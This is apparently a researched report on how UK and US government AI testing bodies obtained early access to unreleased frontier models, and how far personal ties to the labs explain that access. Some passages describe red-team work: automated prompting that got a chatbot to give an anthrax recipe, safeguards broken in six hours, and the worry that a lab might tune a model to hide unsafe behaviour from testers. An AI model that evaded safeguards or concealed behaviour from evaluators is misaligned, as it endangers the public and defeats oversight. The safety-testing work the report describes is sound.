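# Personal ties between government AI testers and frontier labs, and early access to unreleased models

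## Who tests AI models for governments, and on what terms

In pre-release testing, outsiders examine an AI model before the public or paying customers can use it. Since late 2023, two government bodies, one British and one American, have run such tests on models from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No British or American law requires the labs to grant access or stops them from withdrawing it. Some of the officials who run the tests used to work at the labs whose models they examine, so it matters how much this access depends on personal ties.

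### What the tests are for

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ministers expected powerful new models within a year "whose capabilities may not be fully understood", according to the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute's first task was to have tests ready before those models were released. Its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the remote possibility of people losing control of AI. The government also did not want to leave developers to judge the safety of their own models.

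The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described one of these tests. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. This test was of the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that a company uses to stop its model from helping with harm. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Other tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute tells the company about the problems it finds, and the company tries to fix them and reports back.

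Governments could do much of this work on a released product without the lab's permission, but the tests would be later and worse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial product's safeguards can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that limits on how often a customer may query it can leave too few results for sound statistics. Before launch, the model is on the company's own servers and the company decides who can use it, so a government needs the company's permission to test it unless a law lets the government require access.

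### The two institutions

The British body began as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had spent four months building. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government announced that it would divide up that department's work and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

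The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all, so the total is a little uncertain. The newspaper also put the government's backing at £360 million, which would be more than five years of funding at the current rate. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

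The American body is on its third name. It started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the British press release of that month listed it as a partner. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 28 October 2026, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Here, "the US centre" refers to the body under any of these names. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) places it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

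The US centre is much smaller than the UK institute. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, which makes the UK institute's yearly budget almost nine times as large at the newspaper's exchange rate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the centre "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader. The difference matters for the question of ties because the labs are American and the larger, better-funded tester is British. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of what it could do to computer networks, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

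Neither body can make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the UK institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on the labs' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. The institute also has no regulatory power, so it cannot stop a release whatever its tests show. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Burnham was still asking AI companies to be transparent, and that he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

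The US centre says in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that its job is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government and to "facilitate" testing. This wording suggests cooperation more than inspection. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, listed "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's tasks after the 2025 change. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, though a statute would not necessarily give it the power to demand models from developers.

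The Trump administration kept testing voluntary even after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Days after the disclosures, Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the White House had settled the details of tests to measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models.

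### How much a tester gets to see

"Early access" to a model can mean very different things, and it is usually unclear from a headline which kind a government got. Charnock and colleagues classify access by how far into the model the tester can reach.

| Level | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the product on sale | Little about abilities that safeguards hide, and nothing in time for the launch | Least of all |
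| Black-box | Put questions to the unreleased model and read its answers | Dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards, though no one can try every possible question | Little, unless the tester also gets a version without safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and retrain it on chosen data | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do | The tester could work out details of the design, and leaked methods could help attackers |
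| White-box | See and change the model's internal states, and retrain it more freely | Dangerous abilities or bad behaviour that questions alone miss entirely | Reverse engineering, and at worst theft of the model |

The black-box row ranges from a tester with a plain chat window to one who can switch off the filters, read the model's written reasoning, and use a "helpful-only" version that never went through the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues count all of this as black-box because the tester still sees only what goes in and what comes out. The difference matters a great deal to a government worried about weapons, because a refusal from the ordinary version may mean that the model can't help or only that it won't, and the helpful-only version makes it much easier to tell which.

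A tester can have white-box access to a model without receiving a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), a paper on testing general-purpose AI, describes a "de facto" white-box arrangement in which evaluators can run any process they like on the system without copying the weights. The company keeps the model on its own machines, and the tester works through an interface.

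Besides giving testers access to a model, a company can tell them what went into the training data, how it will set up the finished product, what its own tests found and how its safeguards work, either in summary or by sharing the full documents. Accounts of what the UK institute receives differ somewhat. The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, while The New York Times wrote that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if the companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. However, the institute is describing itself while it is hiring, so the newspaper's unqualified statement deserves at least as much weight.

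Deeper access requires a company to place more trust in its evaluators. Evaluators who work with several labs could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and one with a helpful-only model could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues address these risks with non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts, access logs and reading rooms on the company's premises, none of which require evaluators and lab staff to know each other. If personal ties matter anywhere, they probably matter most for deep access, because a leak would be harmful and a lab might reasonably prefer a tester whose discretion it has already seen. This is an inference, and the taxonomy offers no evidence for or against it.

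### How long the testers get

Charnock and colleagues found that testing times ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers have often had much less. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

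In a week, a team can run the tests it already has, try familiar tricks against the safeguards and catch the obvious problems. It usually cannot design a new test for an unfamiliar ability or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. One success is enough to show that a safeguard can be broken, and testers managed that with OpenAI's chatbot in six hours. But to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, testers have to try many different ways of getting it to do so and fail each time. A week leaves little time for that, so a short test that finds no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe.

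Long tests also burden the company. Its staff have to support the evaluators, the launch may be delayed, and the model may change so much during testing that the testers report on a version no customer will use. The length of a test is therefore a rough measure of how much a lab is cooperating with a government.

### Four things that can secure access

A personal tie is a relationship between someone in government and someone at a lab that comes from shared employment, investment or long acquaintance. For example, Jade Leung, the UK institute's vice-chair, formerly led the governance team at OpenAI. Through such a tie, an official could know whom to call at the lab, and that contact could assure colleagues that the institute is competent and keeps secrets. The tie does not commit the company to anything, and it may end when either person changes jobs.

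A public promise binds a company through its reputation. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, lab leaders publicly supported it, so a company that later shut the testers out would have had to explain why. But their statements were vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked forward to "partnering closely", a phrase that doesn't specify a model or a date.

Signed voluntary agreements can set out more exactly who sees what, for how long and under what confidentiality. They also bind institutions, so they can outlast the people who negotiated them. The AI Security Institute, for example, has announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. But a company may decline to sign, and outsiders often cannot tell how much an agreement requires. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not published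 the framework for voluntary tests it finalised in August.

A legal right of access is a power to require a company by law to open a model to testers, with a penalty if it refuses. It is the only one of the four that works on an unwilling company, and neither the UK institute nor the US centre has it. They gained access through one of the other three or for some other reason, such as a lab's own interest in free expert testing or its wish to stay on good terms with a government.

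It is hard to tell whether personal ties, executives' public support or formal agreements led labs to grant access, because the three tend to occur together. The same lab may have a former employee at the institute, a chief executive who has publicly supported testing and a memorandum on file, and each would predict the access that followed. Cases where only some of these factors are present are more useful, such as a lab that opened its models to testers it had no history with, a well-connected official whose former employer withheld access, or access that continued after the person who arranged it had left. Another relevant case is from September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked labs to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access returned only after 17 days. Some of the evidence on such cases is public and some comes from unnamed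 officials. Much of the rest is inferred from who worked where, which can show that a tie existed but not that anyone used it.

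## How British and American testers first got access, 2023–2024

### The promise at Downing Street

Britain's access began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street on 24 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak wanted to know why the three had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger. He invited them to a summit that November and got each of them to agree to let a new government taskforce test their latest models before release.

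In a joint statement from that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the executives agreed to "work closely" with the taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The statement doesn't mention access to models. The first promise of pre-release access therefore seems to have been spoken, and the public knows of it mainly from an article published 20 months later.

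Sunak made a version of the promise public on 12 June, announcing in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three labs had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Downing Street had negotiated this wording with the labs, TIME reported, but nobody had settled the technical details. Under the word "priority", a company could keep the commitment without opening an unreleased model. It could, for example, lift the usual query limits for a government using a model already on sale. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

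### The go-betweens

On the public evidence, Matt Clifford did the most to connect the government with the labs. He ran Entrepreneur First, which backs founders of technology start-ups, and chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He told TIME in 2024 that governments have protocols for communicating with each other, but "until last year they didn't have ...". He helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, then became one of Sunak's two representatives for the November summit and led its negotiations.

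Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. He was a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018, as ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* noted. He agreed to sell his holdings in AI companies where they overlapped with the job. His contribution to the taskforce is clearest within government. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told MPs that Hogarth had built a strong advisory board, whose members included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The board probably made the taskforce more credible to the labs, although Mian did not credit Hogarth with securing access to any particular model.

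Much less is on record about Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street. TIME described a small team there that tried to work out what the labs' promise meant, and de Zoete's job would have put him close to that work. But neither of TIME's accounts mentions him, and any claim about what he personally obtained from the labs would be a guess.

These ties were between leaders. The technology department had hardly any AI researchers when the labs promised access. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he arrived, the department employed only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the minister on AI policy. Jade Leung did not leave OpenAI for the government until October 2023. Friendships between testers and their former colleagues therefore can't explain why the labs agreed to give access in May and June, though they might help explain how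 the labs provided it in 2024.

How much the leaders' ties mattered is harder to judge. Clifford's acquaintance with the lab chiefs and his part in the negotiations are documented, but no one has shown that a lab agreed because of him. There are other good explanations. The prime minister asked in person, and he was offering to spend public money on a problem the labs had called urgent. All three executives had also just signed a warning about AI, so it would have been awkward to refuse to let a government check for the dangers they had described.

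### What the labs refused

The summer's negotiations showed how much access goodwill could secure. Officials had to find out whether the government would receive the models' weights and whether it could run them on its own hardware, with enough security for questions about nuclear secrets or bioweapons. Otherwise, testers would have to connect to a model on a company's computers, where the company could watch the tests.

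The government asked for the weights, and the labs refused. They feared that giving their most valuable property to one government would make it hard to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. They had also spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. Relations became strained. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. TIME reported that they came away believing it was more important to keep the labs friendly than to press them, because a quarrel could end the government's access altogether.

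Clifford knew the lab chiefs, but that did not get the government past this refusal. This suggests that personal ties may speed up talks about something a company is already inclined to give, but are unlikely to secure something it sees as a threat to its business.

The two sides did compromise on how much of the testing the labs could see. Some researchers worried that lab staff who saw the government's tests could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The labs agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed advice on experiments with it could do the same for a dangerous one.

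In November 2023, Clifford described a further protection, which he called "logging-free access", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model. These protections require some trust, since an outsider can't easily check what a company records on its own servers. Knowing the companies' engineers might have made the testers more willing to believe them, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

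### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

At the end of the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, Sunak made the promise sound much bigger by announcing a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

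This time the UK government published a text, *Safety Testing* (2023). It is a statement by the chair of the session and lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Clifford told MPs that nine companies had signed up, probably counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.) In the text, the governments and companies recognise the importance of collaborating on tests of next-generation models, and accept that testing should happen both before and after deployment. But no company commits to giving any model to any particular government, and the text sets no level of access, minimum testing time or consequence for a company that declines.

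One clause arguably weakens the British claim. In it, governments recognise a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this would give the American government that role for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the British government that role for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The statement preserves other governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but that gives Britain no claim on an American model before its release and is much less than "privileged access".

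Ministers and officials described the agreement more generously than its wording justifies. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that the companies had voluntarily signed up "to allow for pre-deployment testing". Clifford had been more candid when MPs pressed him a month earlier. He said the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had entered into it in good faith. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said voluntary commitments were good but would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

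Clifford also told the MPs that the government was negotiating detailed access agreements with the three labs that had made the June promise. He called them "very complex documents" because they had to deal with commercial secrets, intellectual property and security, and he declined to go into much detail. The agreements were still unfinished five months after Sunak had announced the access.

He added that the government was not asking for full model weights "at this stage". He said it needed access in the form the public would have, so a model the public would use through a chatbot could be tested through a chatbot. That was a reasonable principle, but he did not mention that the government had already asked for the weights and the labs had refused.

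The labs may have promised more in private than they agreed to in public. None of them publicly contradicted Sunak, but this is only weak evidence that he did not invent the commitment, because a company in delicate talks with a government has little to gain by correcting the prime minister. Most plausibly, the two sides had a real but loose understanding that each could describe in the way that suited it.

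### The dispute over whether the labs kept their word

In April 2024 Politico reported that the labs had not provided most of the access they had promised. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* summarised the report as finding that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the UK institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without the institute testing them first. Four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and had not let the institute test them either.

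Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said his company was working with the institute on how it might be done. The difficulty is believable, given how long the access agreements were taking, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind faced similar problems and still gave the institute access to a model. DeepMind was the British-based lab, and the UK government had singled it out as a partner when it launched the institute. Closeness to the British state could explain why DeepMind went first at least as well as technical obstacles could.

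Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave a different reason. He said AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. This is consistent with the Bletchley clause about models developed within each country. Meta withheld its models even though Clegg had been Britain's deputy prime minister and few executives at any AI company could have known the British government better. That is awkward for the view that personal ties explain access, but Clegg's connections were with politicians, so the case doesn't show what a tie between researchers might have achieved.

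A commenter on an online forum disputed the Politico story, writing that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it "very wrong". According to this commenter, Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models before deployment, and insiders could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This testimony is second-hand and comes from unnamed people, but Politico's sources were also unnamed, and the institute had said in its third progress report, as techUK summarised it, that it was already conducting pre-deployment testing.

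Later accounts mostly support Politico. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute had tested "a frontier model", singular, before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. In a 2024 profile of Leung, Perrigo, who also wrote TIME's account of the founding, reported that the institute had completed two pre-release tests, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June. TIME later identified Google's Gemini Ultra as another model the institute tested before launch, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said the test had found no significant new risks. So Gemini Ultra was very probably the only model on which the institute had finished a pre-release test by April. The rebuttal could still be partly right if another lab had given the testers some early access that did not lead to a completed test.

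OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in June 2023 to "early or priority access", and releasing models that the institute had not seen was hard to reconcile with the spirit of that agreement. But neither company broke a specific term of the Bletchley text, because it contained none. The case that Meta broke a promise is weaker, since Meta was not one of the three labs in Sunak's June announcement.

MPs took the stricter view. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the reported difficulties "if accurate, a major concern". According to Computer Weekly, the committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that it also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused, and that it treated such a refusal as a breach of the summit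 agreement.

The government has been reluctant to provide a public list of the models being tested, though one would have settled much of the argument. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access as Google DeepMind. In a written answer in January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he declined to give a running commentary on which models were being tested. Outsiders therefore depend on leaks and on what companies disclose, and it is hard to tell whether a company refused access or a test went unannounced.

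### How access widened in 2024

Anthropic opened Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the institute only a couple of months after the Politico story. OpenAI then gave the institute its o1 model before launch. Both companies disclosed the tests in documents released with the models, so the evidence for this access does not depend on anonymous sources.

In November 2024 the institute said it had tested 16 models in its first year. TIME could identify only three that the institute had tested before their public launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. There may have been more, but many of the 16 were already public, and testing those required much less cooperation from the labs.

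Officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading" (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). In her profile, Leung similarly called it the best single place to have a model evaluated across a range of frontier risks. Both were promoting their own organisation, but the timing supports them. The government went from one AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 30 technical staff at the institute by May 2024. The labs became more forthcoming as the team grew, and they had reason to, because a test is of little use to a lab if the testers don't know what to look for.

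However, we can't tell from the timing whether the institute got access through skill or personal ties. It recruited some of its best-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the same hires brought both expertise and friends inside the labs. The labs were also under outside pressure. Politico had embarrassed them, MPs were asking for names, and the Labour Party, which won the July 2024 election, had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Any of these factors could have persuaded a lab that was already close to agreeing.

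Sunak came to regard the voluntary approach as a success. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that companies like OpenAI were "working really well" with the London testers and that the right thing was not to regulate. He had made the original bargain, so he was hardly a neutral judge. The three labs he met in May 2023 had all given testers access to at least one unreleased model within about 18 months, but the labs chose when to do so, and the institute often did not disclose what it found or whether the companies had acted on it.

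### The American agreements

The United States took a more formal approach. On 29 August 2024, its AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. NIST described them as the first of their kind between the American government and the industry.

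The memoranda did not create a legal right of access. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding, and NIST's announcement did not specify how long testers would get or how deep their access to a model would be. The companies may have had political reasons to sign. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the deals came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. The companies could cite a signed agreement with a federal tester when arguing that a state law was unnecessary, but this motive is an inference, and neither company gave it as a reason.

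In Britain, the relationship clearly came before these documents. The lab chiefs agreed in a meeting with the prime minister, official wording followed, and the detailed agreements took months more. Personal contact could start the negotiations, but somebody still had to settle the questions about logs and classified information before testers could begin.

The American institute seems to have signed its agreements before it began testing. Its director looked forward "to beginning" the technical work, according to the release that Quality Digest reprinted. Anthropic and OpenAI had dealt with the American government before, having made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and sat with American officials at Bletchley. The American testers could also draw on British experience. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together on testing,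 and later that year the institutes jointly examined a version of Claude. They found it better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and they could routinely get round its safeguards.

With a memorandum that covers major new models in general, officials can treat access as routine instead of asking a friendly contact for each model as a favour. They can do so even after the people who negotiated the memorandum have left.

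Signed agreements and access seem to have been only loosely connected in 2024. Google DeepMind was absent from the August announcement, although it had been the first lab to give British testers access to an unreleased model. Meta was absent too, four months after Clegg had called the American institute its principal relationship. Even with a signed agreement, testers still had to stay on good terms with the companies. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME of the British system, adding that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The American memoranda were also voluntary, so the US institute had the same reason to be careful.

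## Whom the ties joined, and whether access followed them

### Who had worked where

Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to preserve the UK institute's relationships with labs, had worked at labs himself. He co-led a theorem-proving project at Google Brain, then led OpenAI's Reflection Team and later DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of large language models, according to LawZero's short biography *Geoffrey Irving*. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024. He was a research director there and later chief scientist. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving to found a research nonprofit in California but would stay on as an adviser.

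Jade Leung joined OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser and moved to the British government in October 2023, according to UKTN (2025). BusinessCloud adds that she became OpenAI's governance lead in June 2022. In August 2025 she became the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining chief technology officer of the institute, which tests OpenAI's models.

Less is public about the other ties to Google DeepMind than about Irving's. Chris Summerfield, a research director at the AI Security Institute, is an Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at DeepMind. The institute gives no dates for his time there, and writes that he and Irving "collectively led teams" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Pawan Mudigonda, who was among the institute's leaders by November 2026, also came from Google DeepMind.

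None of these people came from Anthropic. The closest tie to that lab is *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), which Irving, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote together at OpenAI. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. More recently, in September 2025, Rishi Sunak, by then out of office, was seeking clearance to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). ACOBA was the committee that advised former ministers on taking jobs in business.

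Leung and Irving had worked in governance and safety research. Their former colleagues probably include the people who arrange outside testing, which could help. But product managers and executives usually decide when to release a model, and a friend on the safety team may have little influence over them.

### What people have said about the ties

The clearest public claim that these ties mattered comes from an August 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Marta Granados Hernández wrote that the institute had poached top talent from DeepMind and other leading labs, and that this "helped build trust with companies". She gave no example of a lab that became more willing to share after a particular hire, and quoted nobody at a lab on the point. She was also a Google Public Policy Fellow, writing about an institute that tests Google's models. She may well be right, but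 her claim is an outsider's assertion and is weak evidence.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, gave her a somewhat different explanation, crediting its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and "attracting top talent". Talent here means ability, and the article doesn't quote him on contacts.

The same hires brought both ability and contacts, so their effects are hard to separate. If ability persuaded the labs to give access, an equally good researcher from a university would have done just as well, and the personal tie doesn't explain it. Matt Clifford's praise for Leung is similarly ambiguous. When she became the prime minister's adviser, he wrote that she "brings a tonne of experience in frontier labs, VC and government", which could mean that she knows how labs work, whom to call at them, or both.

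Irving, who had led teams at two labs, has written two essays about his move and doesn't claim in either that he helped AISI get access to models. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said he moved because progress on safety was too slow and too few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. In the later essay, he recalled assuming when he left DeepMind that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a lab, partly because researchers there have deeper access to the best models, so he saw leaving as giving up that access. He now thinks he underrated independent research, but he still believes that work needing full white-box access goes most smoothly inside a company.

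Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models, because outside partnerships are an important part of its safety strategy. They did not mention former colleagues, but one wouldn't expect them to, since neither a company nor a government would want to admit that a safety test depended on who knew whom. Public statements therefore can't settle whether access followed personal ties, and the order in which labs gave access is better evidence.

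### Which labs opened up first

OpenAI does not appear to have been among the first labs to share a model with the institute, even though Leung had moved from OpenAI to the government before the institute opened. This is evidence that staff ties did not drive access. In *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, Hersey (2024) reported that when Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of its launch in June 2024, the institute was thought to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The first OpenAI model that the institute is known to have tested before release was o1, later that year.

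Anthropic was therefore ahead of OpenAI, although no former Anthropic employee is known to have been among the institute's leaders. In October 2024 Anthropic also gave the British and American institutes joint access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST, they shared their findings with the company before the public release on 22 October. Irving's old collaboration with Amodei is a weak explanation for this access, because Irving's ties to OpenAI were at least as strong, and AI safety was such a small field in 2018 that ties this loose would connect almost everyone in it.

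The timing doesn't fit Google DeepMind's early lead very well either. The company launched Gemini Ultra in February 2024, two months before Irving's official start. He had already agreed to join and could have helped informally, but he says he spent those months travelling with family, wandering around London and doing some mathematics. Summerfield might have helped more, depending on when he arrived.

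In the public record, the lab with the most senior known alumna at the institute was the slowest of the three to give access. But labs and officials say little about unreleased models, and a single undisclosed OpenAI test from early 2024 would change the order.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has more known alumni among the institute's leaders than any other lab. In 2025 it released its best model without letting the institute test it first.

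Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days had offered it to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. In April, Fortune (2025) asked Google whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google didn't answer, although it had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini. The model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, came out 22 days after the launch and had only a brief section on safety. A fuller version published on 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

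In August, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the UK institute only after releasing it. A spokesperson also said that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception, a claim that is accurate only if checks after release count.

By then 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a pledge made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other companies had promised to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes took part in their testing. The signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) and criticised Google for refusing to confirm whether the UK institute had been involved. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public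 commitments. The Seoul pledge, as TIME described it, was about disclosure, so the signatories had a stronger case against Google's refusal to confirm the institute's involvement than against the missing test.

Google never said why the institute had to wait. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said in April that the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run its own safety tests. Google had also said it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". The most likely explanation is competition, since the company was in a hurry and a government test would have taken time. The model was significant enough to need checking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyber attacks, though not the level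 the company treats as critical.

Irving had left DeepMind only 15 months before the launch, and many of his former colleagues must still have been there, but no test was done in time. We don't know whether anyone at the institute contacted a friend at DeepMind. If nobody did, the case tells us little about what ties can do. It does show that having a lab's alumni at the institute doesn't reliably produce access.

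Access resumed with the next generation, Gemini 3. Google's launch post in November 2025, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, mentioned early access for "bodies like the UK AISI". In December the company signed a memorandum with the UK government that promised the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, close to the wording Sunak had used in June 2023. Irving was at the institute both when Google withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro and when it shared Gemini 3, so his presence can't explain the difference.

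### Releases from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing models in this period. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in August 2025.

According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic let the institute test Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model became the first to complete the 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The same article reports that, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, mentions external jailbreak testing but names no government tester. The institute also published an evaluation of GPT-5.5, which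 Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarised, but it isn't clear whether testing began before or after the model's release.

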